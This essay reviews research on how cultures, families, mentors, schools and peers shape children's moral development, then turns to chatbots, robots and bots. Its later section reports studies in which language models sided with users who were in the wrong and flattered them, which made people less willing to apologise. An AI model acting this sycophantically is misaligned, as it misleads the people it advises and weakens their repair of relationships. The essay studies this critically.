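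The evidence from adults therefore bears more on modularity than on innateness. If thorough searches keep failing to find a specialised process, that is a serious problem for moral grammar, according to which everybody has one. If a search succeeds, the result fits moral grammar, but it also fits accounts on which the process is learned. To decide between them, researchers would have to find out how the specialisation arises and whether it varies with practice, as it does in reading. Dehaene could compare readers with people who had never been taught to read, but researchers cannot make a similar comparison for morality, because anyone who grows up in ordinary human company gets years of practice at it.

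## How societies, mentors and friends change moral development

Nearly all children get some moral practice, but their surroundings differ a great deal, and charities or governments occasionally change them. These differences can support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that surroundings change what people believe is right. Mia might object to different things if she had grown up in Senegal or Vanuatu, and every account in this debate allows for that, even moral grammar, through its parameters. The second is that surroundings build moral competence itself, so Mia would be less competent if she had grown up in worse ones. The niche account adds this second claim, and evidence for the first doesn't establish it.

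A rough way to sort the evidence is to ask what it would take to make children in one place behave like children in another. They differ in which norms they follow if a brief instruction from an adult would be enough, but may differ in capacity if the change would take years of practice. Some studies fall in between because they measure how *much* children care about others. Caring is part of moral competence, so a lasting change in how much children care is to some extent a change in competence, even though they could usually care a little beforehand.

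### Four sweets or one

In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged four to fifteen. The two children sat facing each other while an experimenter laid out small treats for both. The division was either one treat each or four to one. One child could accept it or reject it, and if that child rejected it, neither got anything. A child who rejected unequal divisions more often than equal ones was giving up treats to avoid inequality.

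In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than the other child. They did so by age four to six in the United States and Canada, but not until about ten in a Maya village in Mexico. Children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also came to reject divisions that gave them more, but several years later. The researchers found no sign of this among the children they tested in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal.

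A child who rejects one treat because another child would get four also deprives that child of four. Blake and colleagues think she may be refusing to fall behind a rival, though a moral foundations theorist might see an innate sense of fairness in the first result. Blake and colleagues suggest the Maya children may have been less bothered by getting fewer treats because most of them knew their partners well.

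The second result looks more moral, and culture seems to matter more for it. Blake and colleagues offer several explanations, including Western norms of equality, concern for one's reputation, and frequent trade with strangers, which is associated with more equal sharing among adults. The Ugandan schools had extensive contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain why Uganda differed from the other non-Western sites, but the study didn't test this. The age at which children reject an advantage varies even in rich countries. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) found that Finnish children, even five-year-olds, would throw away a spare item to avoid having more than someone else.

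These differences support the first claim much better than the second. A girl in Dakar who accepts four treats may be able to think about fairness but may also think it silly to waste food, since the game gave her no way to share. Blake and colleagues also point out that children who don't reject an advantage may start doing so as adolescents or adults.

### When children start to follow local norms

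The most informative cross-cultural test of both claims is *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019). The study included 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults from eight societies: Berlin, Phoenix, La Plata in Argentina, Pune in India, the Shuar of Ecuador, the Wichí of Argentina, the people of Tanna in Vanuatu, and the Hadza of Tanzania. Each person chose between taking two rewards and taking one while the other went to an absent, anonymous peer.

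Before choosing, everyone watched a video of a local adult thinking aloud about the options. In the neutral version, the adult said either option was OK. In six of the societies, other children saw an adult say that sharing was right and keeping both was wrong, or the reverse. This let the researchers see how children behaved without guidance and how they responded to a norm they had just heard.

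After the neutral video, 54% of the adults in Phoenix shared, compared with 20% of Shuar and Hadza adults. Adults were more likely to share if they considered sharing the more correct norm, and also if other people in their society did. The youngest children's choices had little relation to those of local adults, but began to match them at about eight and did so reliably at nine or ten. This is good evidence for the first claim, since these children were becoming more like the adults around them and, in that respect, less like children elsewhere.

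Children also responded to the new norms. Hearing in a video that sharing was right more than quadrupled the odds that a child would share, and hearing that it was wrong cut them to just over a third. A child who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of sharing would have a chance of roughly 80% after the first video and 26% after the second. The effect of the video in favor of sharing became reliable at about age six or seven and then grew. A statistical model in which this development was the same in every society fitted the data better than one in which it differed between societies.

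House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop the same psychology for responding to norms, which produces different behaviour in different places. That is close to Sripada and Stich's view. Heyes observes that researchers who hold such views tend to leave open whether any norms are innate, but insist that the mechanism for acquiring them is. However, a common timetable doesn't prove that the mechanism is innate. Adults in all these societies spend years telling children what is right and wrong, and if such conversation builds the ability, similar amounts of it could produce similar timetables. Heyes expects deliberate thinking about norms to gain influence in middle childhood, which is when these children began to conform.

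The age at which children began to respond reliably also differed somewhat between societies. In Berlin and Phoenix, children responded reliably to the videos by age four. House and colleagues suggest that if adults there press young children hard to behave properly, the children may have learned to do whatever an adult calls right. If so, surroundings affected children's capacity to follow norms as well as which norms they followed, though this could also be seen as obedience. Nobody measured how hard adults pressed the children, and two cities are too few to test the explanation. The evidence that responsiveness grows with age is also modest, since a model without that growth fitted the data almost as well.

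Children's choices also increasingly matched both what local adults did and what those adults thought correct, but the researchers couldn't separate the two. Evidence that children mainly follow what is common would favour Heyes's account of how they learn norms, while evidence that they follow what adults approve of and enforce would favour Sripada and Stich's.

Punishment seems to develop on a similar schedule. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) reports on 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The children began to punish other people's selfishness in middle childhood, again with similar trajectories across the societies. Children rescue a puppet's toys at an earlier age, so helping a victim and punishing selfishness may well be different achievements.

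Children can also adapt quickly. According to *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025), children need only brief exposure to a new setting to infer how generous people are there and adjust their own behaviour. A moral capacity does not develop that fast, so these children must already have been able to learn norms, and the new setting changed which norm they followed.

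### Poisoned wells and broken buckets

Differences in how people judge accidents look more like differences in capacity. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues presented short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of foragers, herders or small farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. In the stories, a person hit a man, took a bag, poisoned a village well or ate a forbidden food. Some versions specified whether the act was deliberate or accidental, and others specified only whether the person had a motive.

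Overall, intention or motive increased the odds of a judgement one point harsher on a five-point scale about fivefold. It mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and made no significant overall difference on Yasawa Island in Fiji or among the Himba of Namibia. In some places, people judged a man who poisoned a well by mistake about as harshly as one who did it knowingly.

This is awkward for moral grammar, because the distinction between what someone intends and what merely happens is central to Mikhail's analysis. He could treat the weight of intention as a parameter that each community sets, but then communities would be setting something close to the core of the grammar. People agreed more about excuses. Almost everyone largely excused a man who hit someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Nobody excused a man who hit a weaker person in the sincere belief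 that it was a good way to toughen him up. But Mikhail's two rules don't by themselves predict even the agreement about the fire, since the man hits someone as a means of clearing his path.

It matters for the niche account why some people give intention so little weight. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, distinguish three possible reasons. People might see no benefit in considering what others were thinking, think it improper, or be unable to do it in moral judgement because nobody had taught them. Only the third reason would mean that their surroundings had failed to build part of the capacity.

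Barrett and Saxe reject all three as descriptions of whole societies. They argue that people everywhere consider intentions in some contexts and ignore them in others. Americans, for example, ignore intentions when they fine a driver who didn't realise she was speeding. In Madagascar, people believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children whether or not the couple knew they were related. But the same adults treat a neighbour who breaks a bucket by accident quite differently from one who breaks it on purpose. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, conclude that Malagasy people understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest, but are more worried about the disasters they expect incest to cause.

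Barrett and Saxe also cite as evidence that every society excused self-defence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can see a man with a knife without working out what anybody is thinking. An experiment on Yasawa by Rita McNamara and colleagues provides better evidence. When the researchers drew people's attention to thoughts before asking for a judgement, the islanders changed their answers more than North Americans did. The islanders could evidently take thoughts into account but didn't usually do so, which suggests a difference in norms or habits.

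The participants' answers may not have been comparable. In Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, Dan Sperber objects that notions such as "bad person" and "on purpose" may not match across languages. He also notes that the Yasawans judged everything, including the poisoning, with the same mildness, and may have thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the right way to answer. Clark Barrett replies that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation, and that he and his colleagues preferred to publish good measurements without making up a story to explain them. That is a reasonable defence of collecting the data, but it means the data give very little support to the claim that a culture can create or withhold a moral ability. The answers also don't show how the participants came to judge as they do. To learn that,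 researchers would have to put similar stories to children of different ages in each place.

### A girl, her father and a deer

Researchers can observe scaffolding directly within families. *Evolutionary development of mother–child scaffolding for moral comprehension* (Beck, 2024) describes an experiment in which five-year-olds watched a five-minute film clip with their mothers. In the clip, a girl puts herself in danger over an injured deer, and her father means to shoot the animal to end its suffering. Thirty-one pairs then discussed the clip and fourteen did not. Each child then retold the story alone.

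Children who had discussed the clip remembered more of what happened and understood much more about what the characters thought and felt. Those who had not discussed it used no words for emotions or other inner states. Among the pairs who talked, children described the characters' minds more fully when the conversation included more questions, longer exchanges, more corrections and more emotion words.

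This is directly relevant to the second claim, because noticing what others feel is part of moral competence. But the comparison group had no discussion, so we can't tell whether the mothers' guidance helped or whether any chat about the film would have helped as much. Children may also have repeated what their mothers had just said. To show that the conversation had built an ability, researchers would need to test the children on a different story some weeks later.

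Beck closely analyses the conversation of one mother and son. He chose them because the mother, unlike the others, kept asking why the characters acted as they did and got her son to judge them. Their conversation is a vivid example of the scaffolding Sterelny describes, but such conversations may be unusual. The other long discussions that touched on the film's moral issues dealt only with the deer, and no child in them could accept that the father should shoot it. If moral competence required scaffolding of this quality, it would be much less common.

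An experiment in Italian nurseries comes closer to measuring a change in conduct. Ilaria Grazzani and colleagues reported in 2016 that two- and three-year-olds who regularly talked with an adult about the emotions in short stories gained more in understanding emotions and in prosocial behaviour than children who only heard the stories. Barrett and Saxe describe research among the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, whose parents and young children mention beliefs and desires much less often than North American families do. If conversation about minds builds moral understanding, Ku Waru children should be slower to excuse accidents, even when local norms allow the excuse.

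### What twins add

Most research on families is correlational, and parents who talk a lot about feelings also pass on their genes. Twin studies try to separate the two influences. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes:

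heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If identical twins resemble each other more than heritability explains, researchers attribute the excess to surroundings the twins share, such as their parents' rules. They attribute differences between identical twins to separate experiences and measurement error.

In 2006, Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin published a study of more than 9,000 pairs of British twins whose parents rated how kind and helpful the children were. At age two, genes accounted for 32% of the differences between children and shared surroundings for 47%. By age seven, the figures were 61% and 3%. These figures imply that the correlation between twins' ratings fell from about 0.79 to 0.64 for identical pairs and from 0.63 to 0.34 for fraternal pairs. Teachers' ratings at seven gave similar results. Estimates from behaviour can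 be lower. When David Cesarini and colleagues had adult Swedish twins divide money with others, genes accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in giving.

The 3% figure seems hard to reconcile with the niche account, because if parents arrange moral learning, which parents a child has should matter more by the age of seven. Part of the answer is that heritability concerns differences between the people in a study, not how any of them acquired the ability. Nearly all British families talk to their children, scold them for hitting and send them to school. A niche that everyone has can be essential without explaining any differences, just as schools explain why Finns can read but not why one Finn in a class reads better than another.

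Genes can also work through the niche by influencing a child's temperament. If a cheerful baby gets more smiles and more practice at cooperating, twin researchers will count the result as genetic, even though other people did the teaching. Niche theorists still shouldn't dismiss the twin figures entirely, because they make it unlikely that differences between ordinary homes have large and lasting effects on how kind children are.

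### A mentor for a year

Random assignment deals with the genetic problem, because chance gives both groups the same genes on average. In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018; later version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020) used it to study Balu und Du, a German programme that pairs a primary-school child with a volunteer for a year. The researchers wrote to families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged roughly seven to nine. They took 590 interested families who were poor, had little education or had a single parent, and randomly chose 212 to be offered a mentor. The other 378 were the control group.

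On average, the programme involved about 92 hours of contact over the year, less than two hours a week, and cost about 1,000 euros per child. The researchers combined three measures into a score for prosociality: how much children gave away in three sharing games, how much they said they trusted people, and how considerate their mothers said they were. Afterwards, children whose families had been offered a mentor scored 27.3% of a standard deviation higher than the control group. That puts the average child in the mentored group above about 61% of the control group. Before counting the effect of mentoring, the gap between poorer and better-off children was 22.6% of a standard deviation, so the programme closed it. The difference between the mentored and control groups remained two years after the programme ended.

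These results call for some caution. The mothers knew whether their children had mentors, which could have biased their ratings. About 15% of the families who began the study missed the interviews at the end of the year, and about 16% of the rest had dropped out two years later. The parents who answered a letter about mentoring were also presumably keener on it than the average parent. These problems seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, and because it lasted two years, it is hard to dismiss as a passing wish to please.

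The trial shows that surroundings can change how much children care about others, which goes beyond changing what they think is right. It doesn't show that a mentor creates the capacity to care, since the control children also shared and trusted. The researchers' attempt to explain the effect is more helpful to niche theorists. They attribute roughly 40% of it to contact with a very prosocial adult and another 20% to more time spent in intense joint activity. These percentages are less certain than the main result because the researchers didn't assign the two factors separately. But if they are roughly right, example and company explain much of the effect, and a theory in which adults mostly punish violations omits both.

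The trial also conflicts less with the twin studies than it first appears to, because twin researchers measure the effects of differences that already exist between homes. Few of these children would otherwise have had a mentor, so having one can matter even if those existing differences explain little.

Mentoring doesn't always help. Kosse and colleagues mention a 1978 paper by Joan McCord, who followed up boys in Massachusetts some thirty years after a programme had given them counsellors. On several measures, including repeated crime, the men who had been in the programme did worse than the control group. In 1999 Thomas Dishion, McCord and François Poulin traced much of the harm to boys whom the programme had sent to summer camp more than once. They suspected that the boys had encouraged one another's bad behaviour there. The other children a child meets through a well-meaning adult may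 therefore influence the child more than the adult does.

### Rich and poor in the same class

Gautam Rao's *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (2019) studied a case in which putting children together turned out better. In 2007 the government of Delhi made many private schools offer a fifth of their new places free to poor children. Rao compared wealthy pupils who had poor classmates with those who had none, either because they had started school a year or two before the change or because their schools were exempt or had not yet complied.

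Pupils with poor classmates volunteered more for charity and gave more in sharing games, even when the recipient was rich. They were also more willing to play with poor children from another school. In one experiment, pupils watched everybody run and then chose teammates for a relay race. Some preferred a slower rich child to a faster poor one, but those with poor classmates were less likely to do this. Some schools grouped pupils for work by alphabetical order of first name, and Rao used this to show that personal contact caused much of the change, not only changes in teaching such as lessons on kindness.

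Moral foundations theorists might say that mixed classes changed whom these children counted as "us" without changing their underlying moral capacities. The greater generosity towards *rich* recipients makes that less convincing, since they already counted as "us". But Rao tested pupils who still shared a school with poor children, so his results don't show whether the effect would last after they left. The children had also been learning about right and wrong for years, so the results may show that mixed classes extended an existing moral capacity, but not that they built one.

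### Orphanages and wars

If surroundings build moral competence, severely deprived children should lack some of it. In 2000, many infants in Romanian orphanages still received little attention from any regular caregiver. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah recruited 136 of them, aged six to thirty-one months, for the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, and randomly assigned half to foster families that the project trained and supported. The others stayed in the usual system, though many later left the institutions.

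In 2015, Kathryn Humphreys and colleagues reported on the children's callous and unemotional traits, such as indifference to others' feelings and lack of guilt, at about age twelve. Children who had been in institutions showed more of these traits than children who never had. Boys assigned to foster care showed fewer than boys who were not, but girls showed no such difference. Caregivers' readiness to respond to a child's distress, but not their general warmth, statistically accounted for the benefit, which fits Narvaez's emphasis on quick responses. Because the effect appeared in only one sex, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even so, this is some of the best evidence for the second claim, because it comes from a randomised trial, spans about a decade and concerns whether children are moved by other people at all.

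A nativist can answer that even an inherited mechanism needs decent conditions to grow. Severe deprivation also damages much more than morality. In a British study of children adopted from Romania, those who had spent over six months in institutions had high rates of inattention and of indiscriminate friendliness to strangers, which often continued into adulthood. Children who can't attend to people will have trouble learning anything from them. So the Romanian evidence shows that part of moral competence requires ordinary care, but not that the care supplies the content. A better test is still whether neglect impairs children's ability to give reasons but not their judgements about hitting, and previously institutionalised children would be the obvious group to study.

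House and colleagues cite research in which children who had lived through civil war between the ages of seven and twelve became markedly more egalitarian in sharing games, and the effect seemed to last for life. Exposure between three and six had no such effect. Seven to twelve is also roughly the age at which children in House's own study began to choose as local adults did, and at which the German children met their mentors. Surroundings may have an unusually strong influence on how children treat others during middle childhood, though the mentoring study did not include toddlers or teenagers for comparison.

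### Do friends make each other better?

By twelve, Leo will spend much of his time with friends, and they will probably resemble him. If he and his friends all cheat at games, they may have taught him to, or he may have chosen them because they don't mind his cheating. Researchers call the first process influence and the second selection. They can't tell the two apart from a single survey, because both produce groups of similar friends.

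Hadza foragers provide an unusually clear example among adults, because they often move between camps. Kristopher Smith and colleagues followed them over several years and had them play a game in which each person could contribute to a common pot. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment* recounts that camps kept differing in generosity even as people moved between them. There was little sign that generous people had caused these differences by seeking each other out, and individuals weren't consistently generous or mean from year to year. The best predictor of what someone gave was what their current campmates gave.

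Schoolchildren rarely change groups so conveniently, so researchers survey the same classes repeatedly, asking who is friends with whom and how each child behaves. They then fit what Tom Snijders and colleagues call a stochastic actor-oriented model. It treats the time between two surveys as a long series of small changes. At each one, a child may add or drop a friend, or move a step up or down on some scale of behaviour. The model gives every option a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

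P(option) = exp(score of option) / sum of exp(score) over all available options

One part of the score represents a preference for befriending similar children (selection), and another represents a tendency to become like existing friends (influence). The computer simulates the period many times and adjusts the weight of each part until the simulated classes look like the real one.

Suppose Leo scores 2 on a five-point scale of readiness to excuse wrongdoing, all his friends score 4, and each step towards them doubles the weight of an option. Moving up to 3, staying at 2 and dropping to 1 then have weights of 4, 2 and 1, so their probabilities are about 57%, 29% and 14%. Without influence, and ignoring everything else, each would be about 33%. One such step doesn't prove influence, but the difference becomes detectable over hundreds of children. The order of events is the main evidence for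 telling influence from selection. Similarity that was already there when the friends met suggests selection, while similarity that developed afterwards suggests influence.

The psychologist Albert Bandura called excuses like these moral disengagement. Leo may know that taking things is wrong but tell himself that everyone does it, that Sam started it or that nobody really got hurt. Simona Caravita and colleagues (2014) followed 133 Italian children aged nine to ten and 236 adolescents aged eleven to fourteen for a year. The adolescents' readiness to make such excuses moved towards that of their friends, but the younger children's did not. Friends can therefore weaken the link between moral judgement and motivation in someone who already has both.

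The evidence that kindness spreads in the same way is weaker. Jan Kornelis Dijkstra and Christian Berger (2018) followed about 600 pupils in sixteen Chilean classrooms for a year. Prosocial pupils tended to attract more friends, particularly in the girls' classes, but the study did not find that having prosocial friends made pupils more prosocial. If this is typical, much of the similarity in kindness between friends may come from how pupils choose their friends. One year in one country isn't enough to be confident of that, and such a study could easily miss a small influence.

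These models also assume, perhaps wrongly, that no unmeasured trait affects both which friends children choose and how they later behave. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas pointed out in 2011 that if such a trait exists, selection will look like influence. Two boys might become friends because both are starting to resent school, and that resentment might lead both to begin making excuses six months later. Repeated surveys reduce the problem but don't remove it.

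Experiments avoid this by controlling what peers do. Jorien van Hoorn and colleagues (2016) had 197 Dutch adolescents aged twelve to sixteen divide tokens between themselves and their group while other young people appeared to comment on their choices. Participants gave more when peers approved of generous decisions and less when peers approved of selfish ones. Because the feedback was assigned at random, the difference was due to peer influence. But the experiment lasted one session and involved strangers and a few tokens, whereas Leo's friends have years to influence him. To measure the effect of those years, researchers would have to assign children's companions, as the Delhi government partly did, or control how some of those companions behave, as experimenters do when they place bots in human networks.

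## Artificial agents as an influence on people's moral development

By fourteen, Leo may talk about his quarrels with a chatbot as well as with his friends. Suppose he has read one of Sam's private messages aloud to the others, and Sam has stopped speaking to him. Leo tells the chatbot what happened and asks whether he did anything wrong. A parent might get him to think about how Sam felt, a friend might call him an idiot, and an adviser might suggest how to put things right. An artificial agent is a software system or robot that acts towards a goal with some independence and interacts with people or other agents. It can produce all of these replies, but it is less clear whether Leo would learn the same things from them.

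Many teenagers already ask such questions. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion, a chatbot used for personal conversation, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had chosen one over a human being for a serious conversation. That autumn, a Pew Research Center survey about chatbots in general found that a smaller share of American teenagers, 12%, had used one for emotional support or advice. Much of the difference probably comes from how the surveys worded their questions. In Britain, the charity Internet Matters reported in 2025 that 64% of children aged 9 to 17 used chatbots, and about a third of these users said it was like talking to a friend. None of the surveys measured how the conversations affected users' morals.

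### Does the teacher have to hold the norm?

By Heyes's test, a child has learned only *about* others, not *from* them, if she would have learned as much among people who lacked the competence. Likewise, an object can change how people behave without anyone learning morality from it. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) discusses Bruno Latour's example of a speed bump. A police officer, a road sign and a speed bump can all enforce the same rule to drive slowly, and Latour concluded that morality lies in things as well as in people. Other philosophers call a speed bump, but not a pothole, a moral agent because its designers meant it to slow cars down.

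Brey thinks this stretches the term too far. In ordinary philosophical usage, a moral agent can reason about right and wrong, and other people expect it to behave well and hold it responsible when it doesn't. A speed bump meets none of these conditions. Brey instead calls it a "moral factor", meaning a part of some network of people and objects that has moral implications.

A thing can pass on a norm that it doesn't hold, provided that people who hold the norm have shaped what it presents to the learner. For example, a sign that reads "Slow: school" gives a learner driver a rule and a hint of the reason for it. The sign holds no norms, so she learns both from the council. Books work in the same way. A speed bump also makes her slow down, but she is only learning about the road, since she would slow down just as much for a pothole.

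The same could be true of a chatbot, since competent adults wrote most of its training text. Leo could learn from those adults through it whether or not it has moral competence of its own. To teach him, though, feedback has to depend on what he does, as the adults' reactions did for Heyes's child learning to bow. If the chatbot would have replied just as warmly whether or not Leo had betrayed a confidence, he can learn only about the chatbot from its approval, not about betraying confidences.

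Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, describe a way of learning that doesn't need even this much. They imagine two colleagues who regularly tease each other about having messed up the statistics in their latest papers. One day the joke prompts one of them to think back over her draft, and she realises she has made a mistake that her colleague didn't know about. Landes and colleagues call this learning by inspiration, and contrast it with deference, where we believe something because a source we trust has told us. Inspiration relies on the learner's own judgement, so it doesn't require a reliable source as deference does.

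An artificial system can help someone see a moral point without holding a norm or any other attitude. This works better for adults than for small children, because a three-year-old who can't yet work out why snatching is wrong will get little from a remark that happens to be apt. A joke can prompt the right thought once by chance, but a source that does so day after day must be drawing on somebody's competence.

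### Three robots and some lines

People also go along with others without learning anything from them. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but participants often gave a wrong one if everybody before them had. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with three small humanoid robots. The robots answered before the participant, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer.

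Of the 60 adults who took part, 20 worked alone, 20 sat with three human actors and 20 sat with the robots. The adults made more mistakes when the actors gave wrong answers, but not when the robots did. Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. In the rounds where the robots were wrong, the children with robots got about 75% right, compared with about 87% for the children working alone, a difference of one or two mistakes per child. About 74% of the mistakes in the robot group matched the robots' answer, whereas random guessing between the two wrong lines would have matched it half the time. The children did no worse when the robots were right, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

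Judging lines isn't a moral task, and the experimenters recorded only what children said in front of the robots, so the children may have kept their own opinions. The study also had no comparison group with child actors, so we can't tell whether robots exert more or less pressure than classmates do. Vollmer and colleagues add that the children may have been deferring to the adult who had introduced the robots. The pressure would then have come from a person through the robots. The result would still matter, since most robots that children meet will have an adult or a company behind them. The children were also around the age at which children in House's study began to choose as local adults did.

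### Bots among people

The sociologist Nicholas Christakis and Hirokazu Shirado have studied bots that influence people without pressuring them. In 2017 they placed about 4,000 people in 230 online networks of 20 positions each. Each person had to pick one of three colours, avoiding any their neighbours had chosen, and could see only those neighbours. Groups tended to get stuck in arrangements that looked fine to most members but left a clash somewhere. In some networks, bots held three of the positions. When these bots were well connected and chose colours at random 10% of the time, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6%, because the random moves dislodged people from arrangements that weren't working.

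The coordination task did not require anyone to give anything up. Shirado and Christakis came closer to morality in 2020 with a game in which 1,024 people in 64 networks could each pay to benefit their neighbours. The most successful bots changed the ties around them by intervening in people's choice of partners. With these bots, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game. Bots that only rewarded cooperation with cooperation did less well.

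These bots are a good example of Brey's moral factors. They understood nothing about fairness, but they changed whom people dealt with, and people then treated each other better. Mixed classes in Delhi also seem to have worked partly through contact. We don't know whether the players were any more generous the next day.

Machines can also remove opportunities to practise consideration. In 2023 Shirado, Shunichi Kasahara and Christakis had 150 pairs of people remotely drive small robotic vehicles past each other. Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way. Automatic steering, which avoided the collision for them, kept them from developing a habit of returning the favour, and this effect persisted after the experimenters switched the system off. An hour or so in a laboratory is very different from a childhood, but a niche theorist would expect this finding, because people who never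 need to give way don't practise doing it.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that models of mixed human and artificial groups usually treat the artificial agents as independent of one another, but one company or interest group may own many of them. If Leo's friends gradually adopt a bad norm, it mostly harms people they know, whereas one change to a popular chatbot could reach millions of friendship groups at once.

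### Advice on whom to sacrifice

The adults who resisted the robots could see the lines for themselves. Adults are easier to influence on moral dilemmas, where they have much less to check an adviser against.

In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave 767 Americans a trolley problem, either Switch or Footbridge, along with advice written by an early version of ChatGPT. Some of the advice favoured sacrificing one person to save five, and some opposed it. Participants' judgements shifted towards the advice they read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

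The study found the inconsistency in one early chatbot, and later ones may be more consistent. Its finding about readers is more likely to hold. The chatbot's advice reflected no consistent view, so readers could not acquire a norm from it, but it still changed their judgments. The same researchers later compared advice given with and without reasons. People followed the advice without reasons just as readily, including when they thought it came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, chatbots are a problem mainly because they make advice so accessible.

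Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's answers to moral questions as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. But a change in an adult's judgment about a runaway train, measured minutes after receiving advice, isn't moral development unless the person also judges the next case differently without asking for advice.

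### Taking Leo's side

Leo's question about Sam is closer to the ones that Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (preprint October 2025; published in *Science*, March 2026). "Sycophantic" here means excessively agreeable or flattering. The researchers first gave 11 language models several sets of questions and statements, including 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

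Because Cheng and colleagues chose posts on which the crowd had condemned the poster, the models could differ from the crowd only by being more lenient. Even so, half is a high rate of disagreement. On average across their material, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. These models include GPT-4o and others that companies have since replaced, so the exact rates may be out of date.

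Three experiments with 2,405 American adults then tested the effects of such flattery. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that took their side or one that didn't. Those who got the flattering chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when participants only imagined a quarrel. Participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% of those who had read unflattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

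The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This may be the most important detail for moral development, because parents often direct a child's attention to the person he has upset, as Leo's teacher did. A chatbot that tells Leo he was only having a laugh does not direct his attention to Sam.

| Experiment | Increase in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to make amends |
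|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying how human the reply sounded | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, varying who supposedly wrote the reply | 43% | 21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% | 10% |

These figures compare people told they were right with people told they were wrong, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had considered using neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. The experiments also measured intentions, in adults with a mean age of 38. Teenagers could be more susceptible, or less so if they are used to friends who disagree with them.

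Telling participants that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but did not change how much the flattery affected them. So a friend who always took Leo's side would presumably harm him as much per conversation. But most friends don't always take his side, partly because they have something at stake. They may like Sam too, or wonder what Leo reads out about *them*. A chatbot has no such reason to disagree with him, and its developer may have a reason to keep it agreeable, since participants rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for advice.

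### A friend with no needs

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, argue that how an artificial agent should behave depends on the relationship it stands in for. They imagine a chatbot that responds to a lonely, depressed user by changing the subject and recommending that he seek help elsewhere. That response would be sensible for a maths tutor but a serious failure in a mental health app.

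In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) describe four functions that a relationship may serve: care, fair exchange, hierarchy and mating. In earlier research, Americans thought siblings should look after each other without keeping track of who owes what or giving orders. They expected more exchange and hierarchy between a boss and an employee. These expectations predicted which acts other people would judge wrong in each relationship. Children therefore have to learn much of morality separately for each kind of relationship, and they learn it by being a sibling, pupil or friend.

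A companion can imitate the helpful side of a friendship, but it gives Leo little practice at being a friend himself. Reinecke and colleagues assume that current systems are not sentient and have no needs. If that is right, Leo can ignore his companion for a month without hurting anyone, whereas he would lose Sam's friendship if he did the same to Sam. Reinecke and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an artificial parent or sibling in the foreseeable future. Earp and colleagues worry that users could carry unrealistic expectations into human relationships, so that someone used to a companion that never tires might come to find people hard work. They also stress that a company always stands between the user and the system and shapes their relationship. Parents and friends have mixed motives too, but a company doesn't usually shape those relationships.

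One response is to build machines that react properly to blame and praise. People already blame computers when a shared game goes badly. We normally expect an excuse or an apology when we blame someone, and a child who regularly blames things that never respond might lose the habit of holding anybody responsible. A household robot that recognised a complaint and offered to repair the damage could help preserve that habit without pretending to have feelings. McGeer's view that people become responsible by having to answer for themselves gives this proposal some support, although her view concerns the person being blamed rather than the one blaming.

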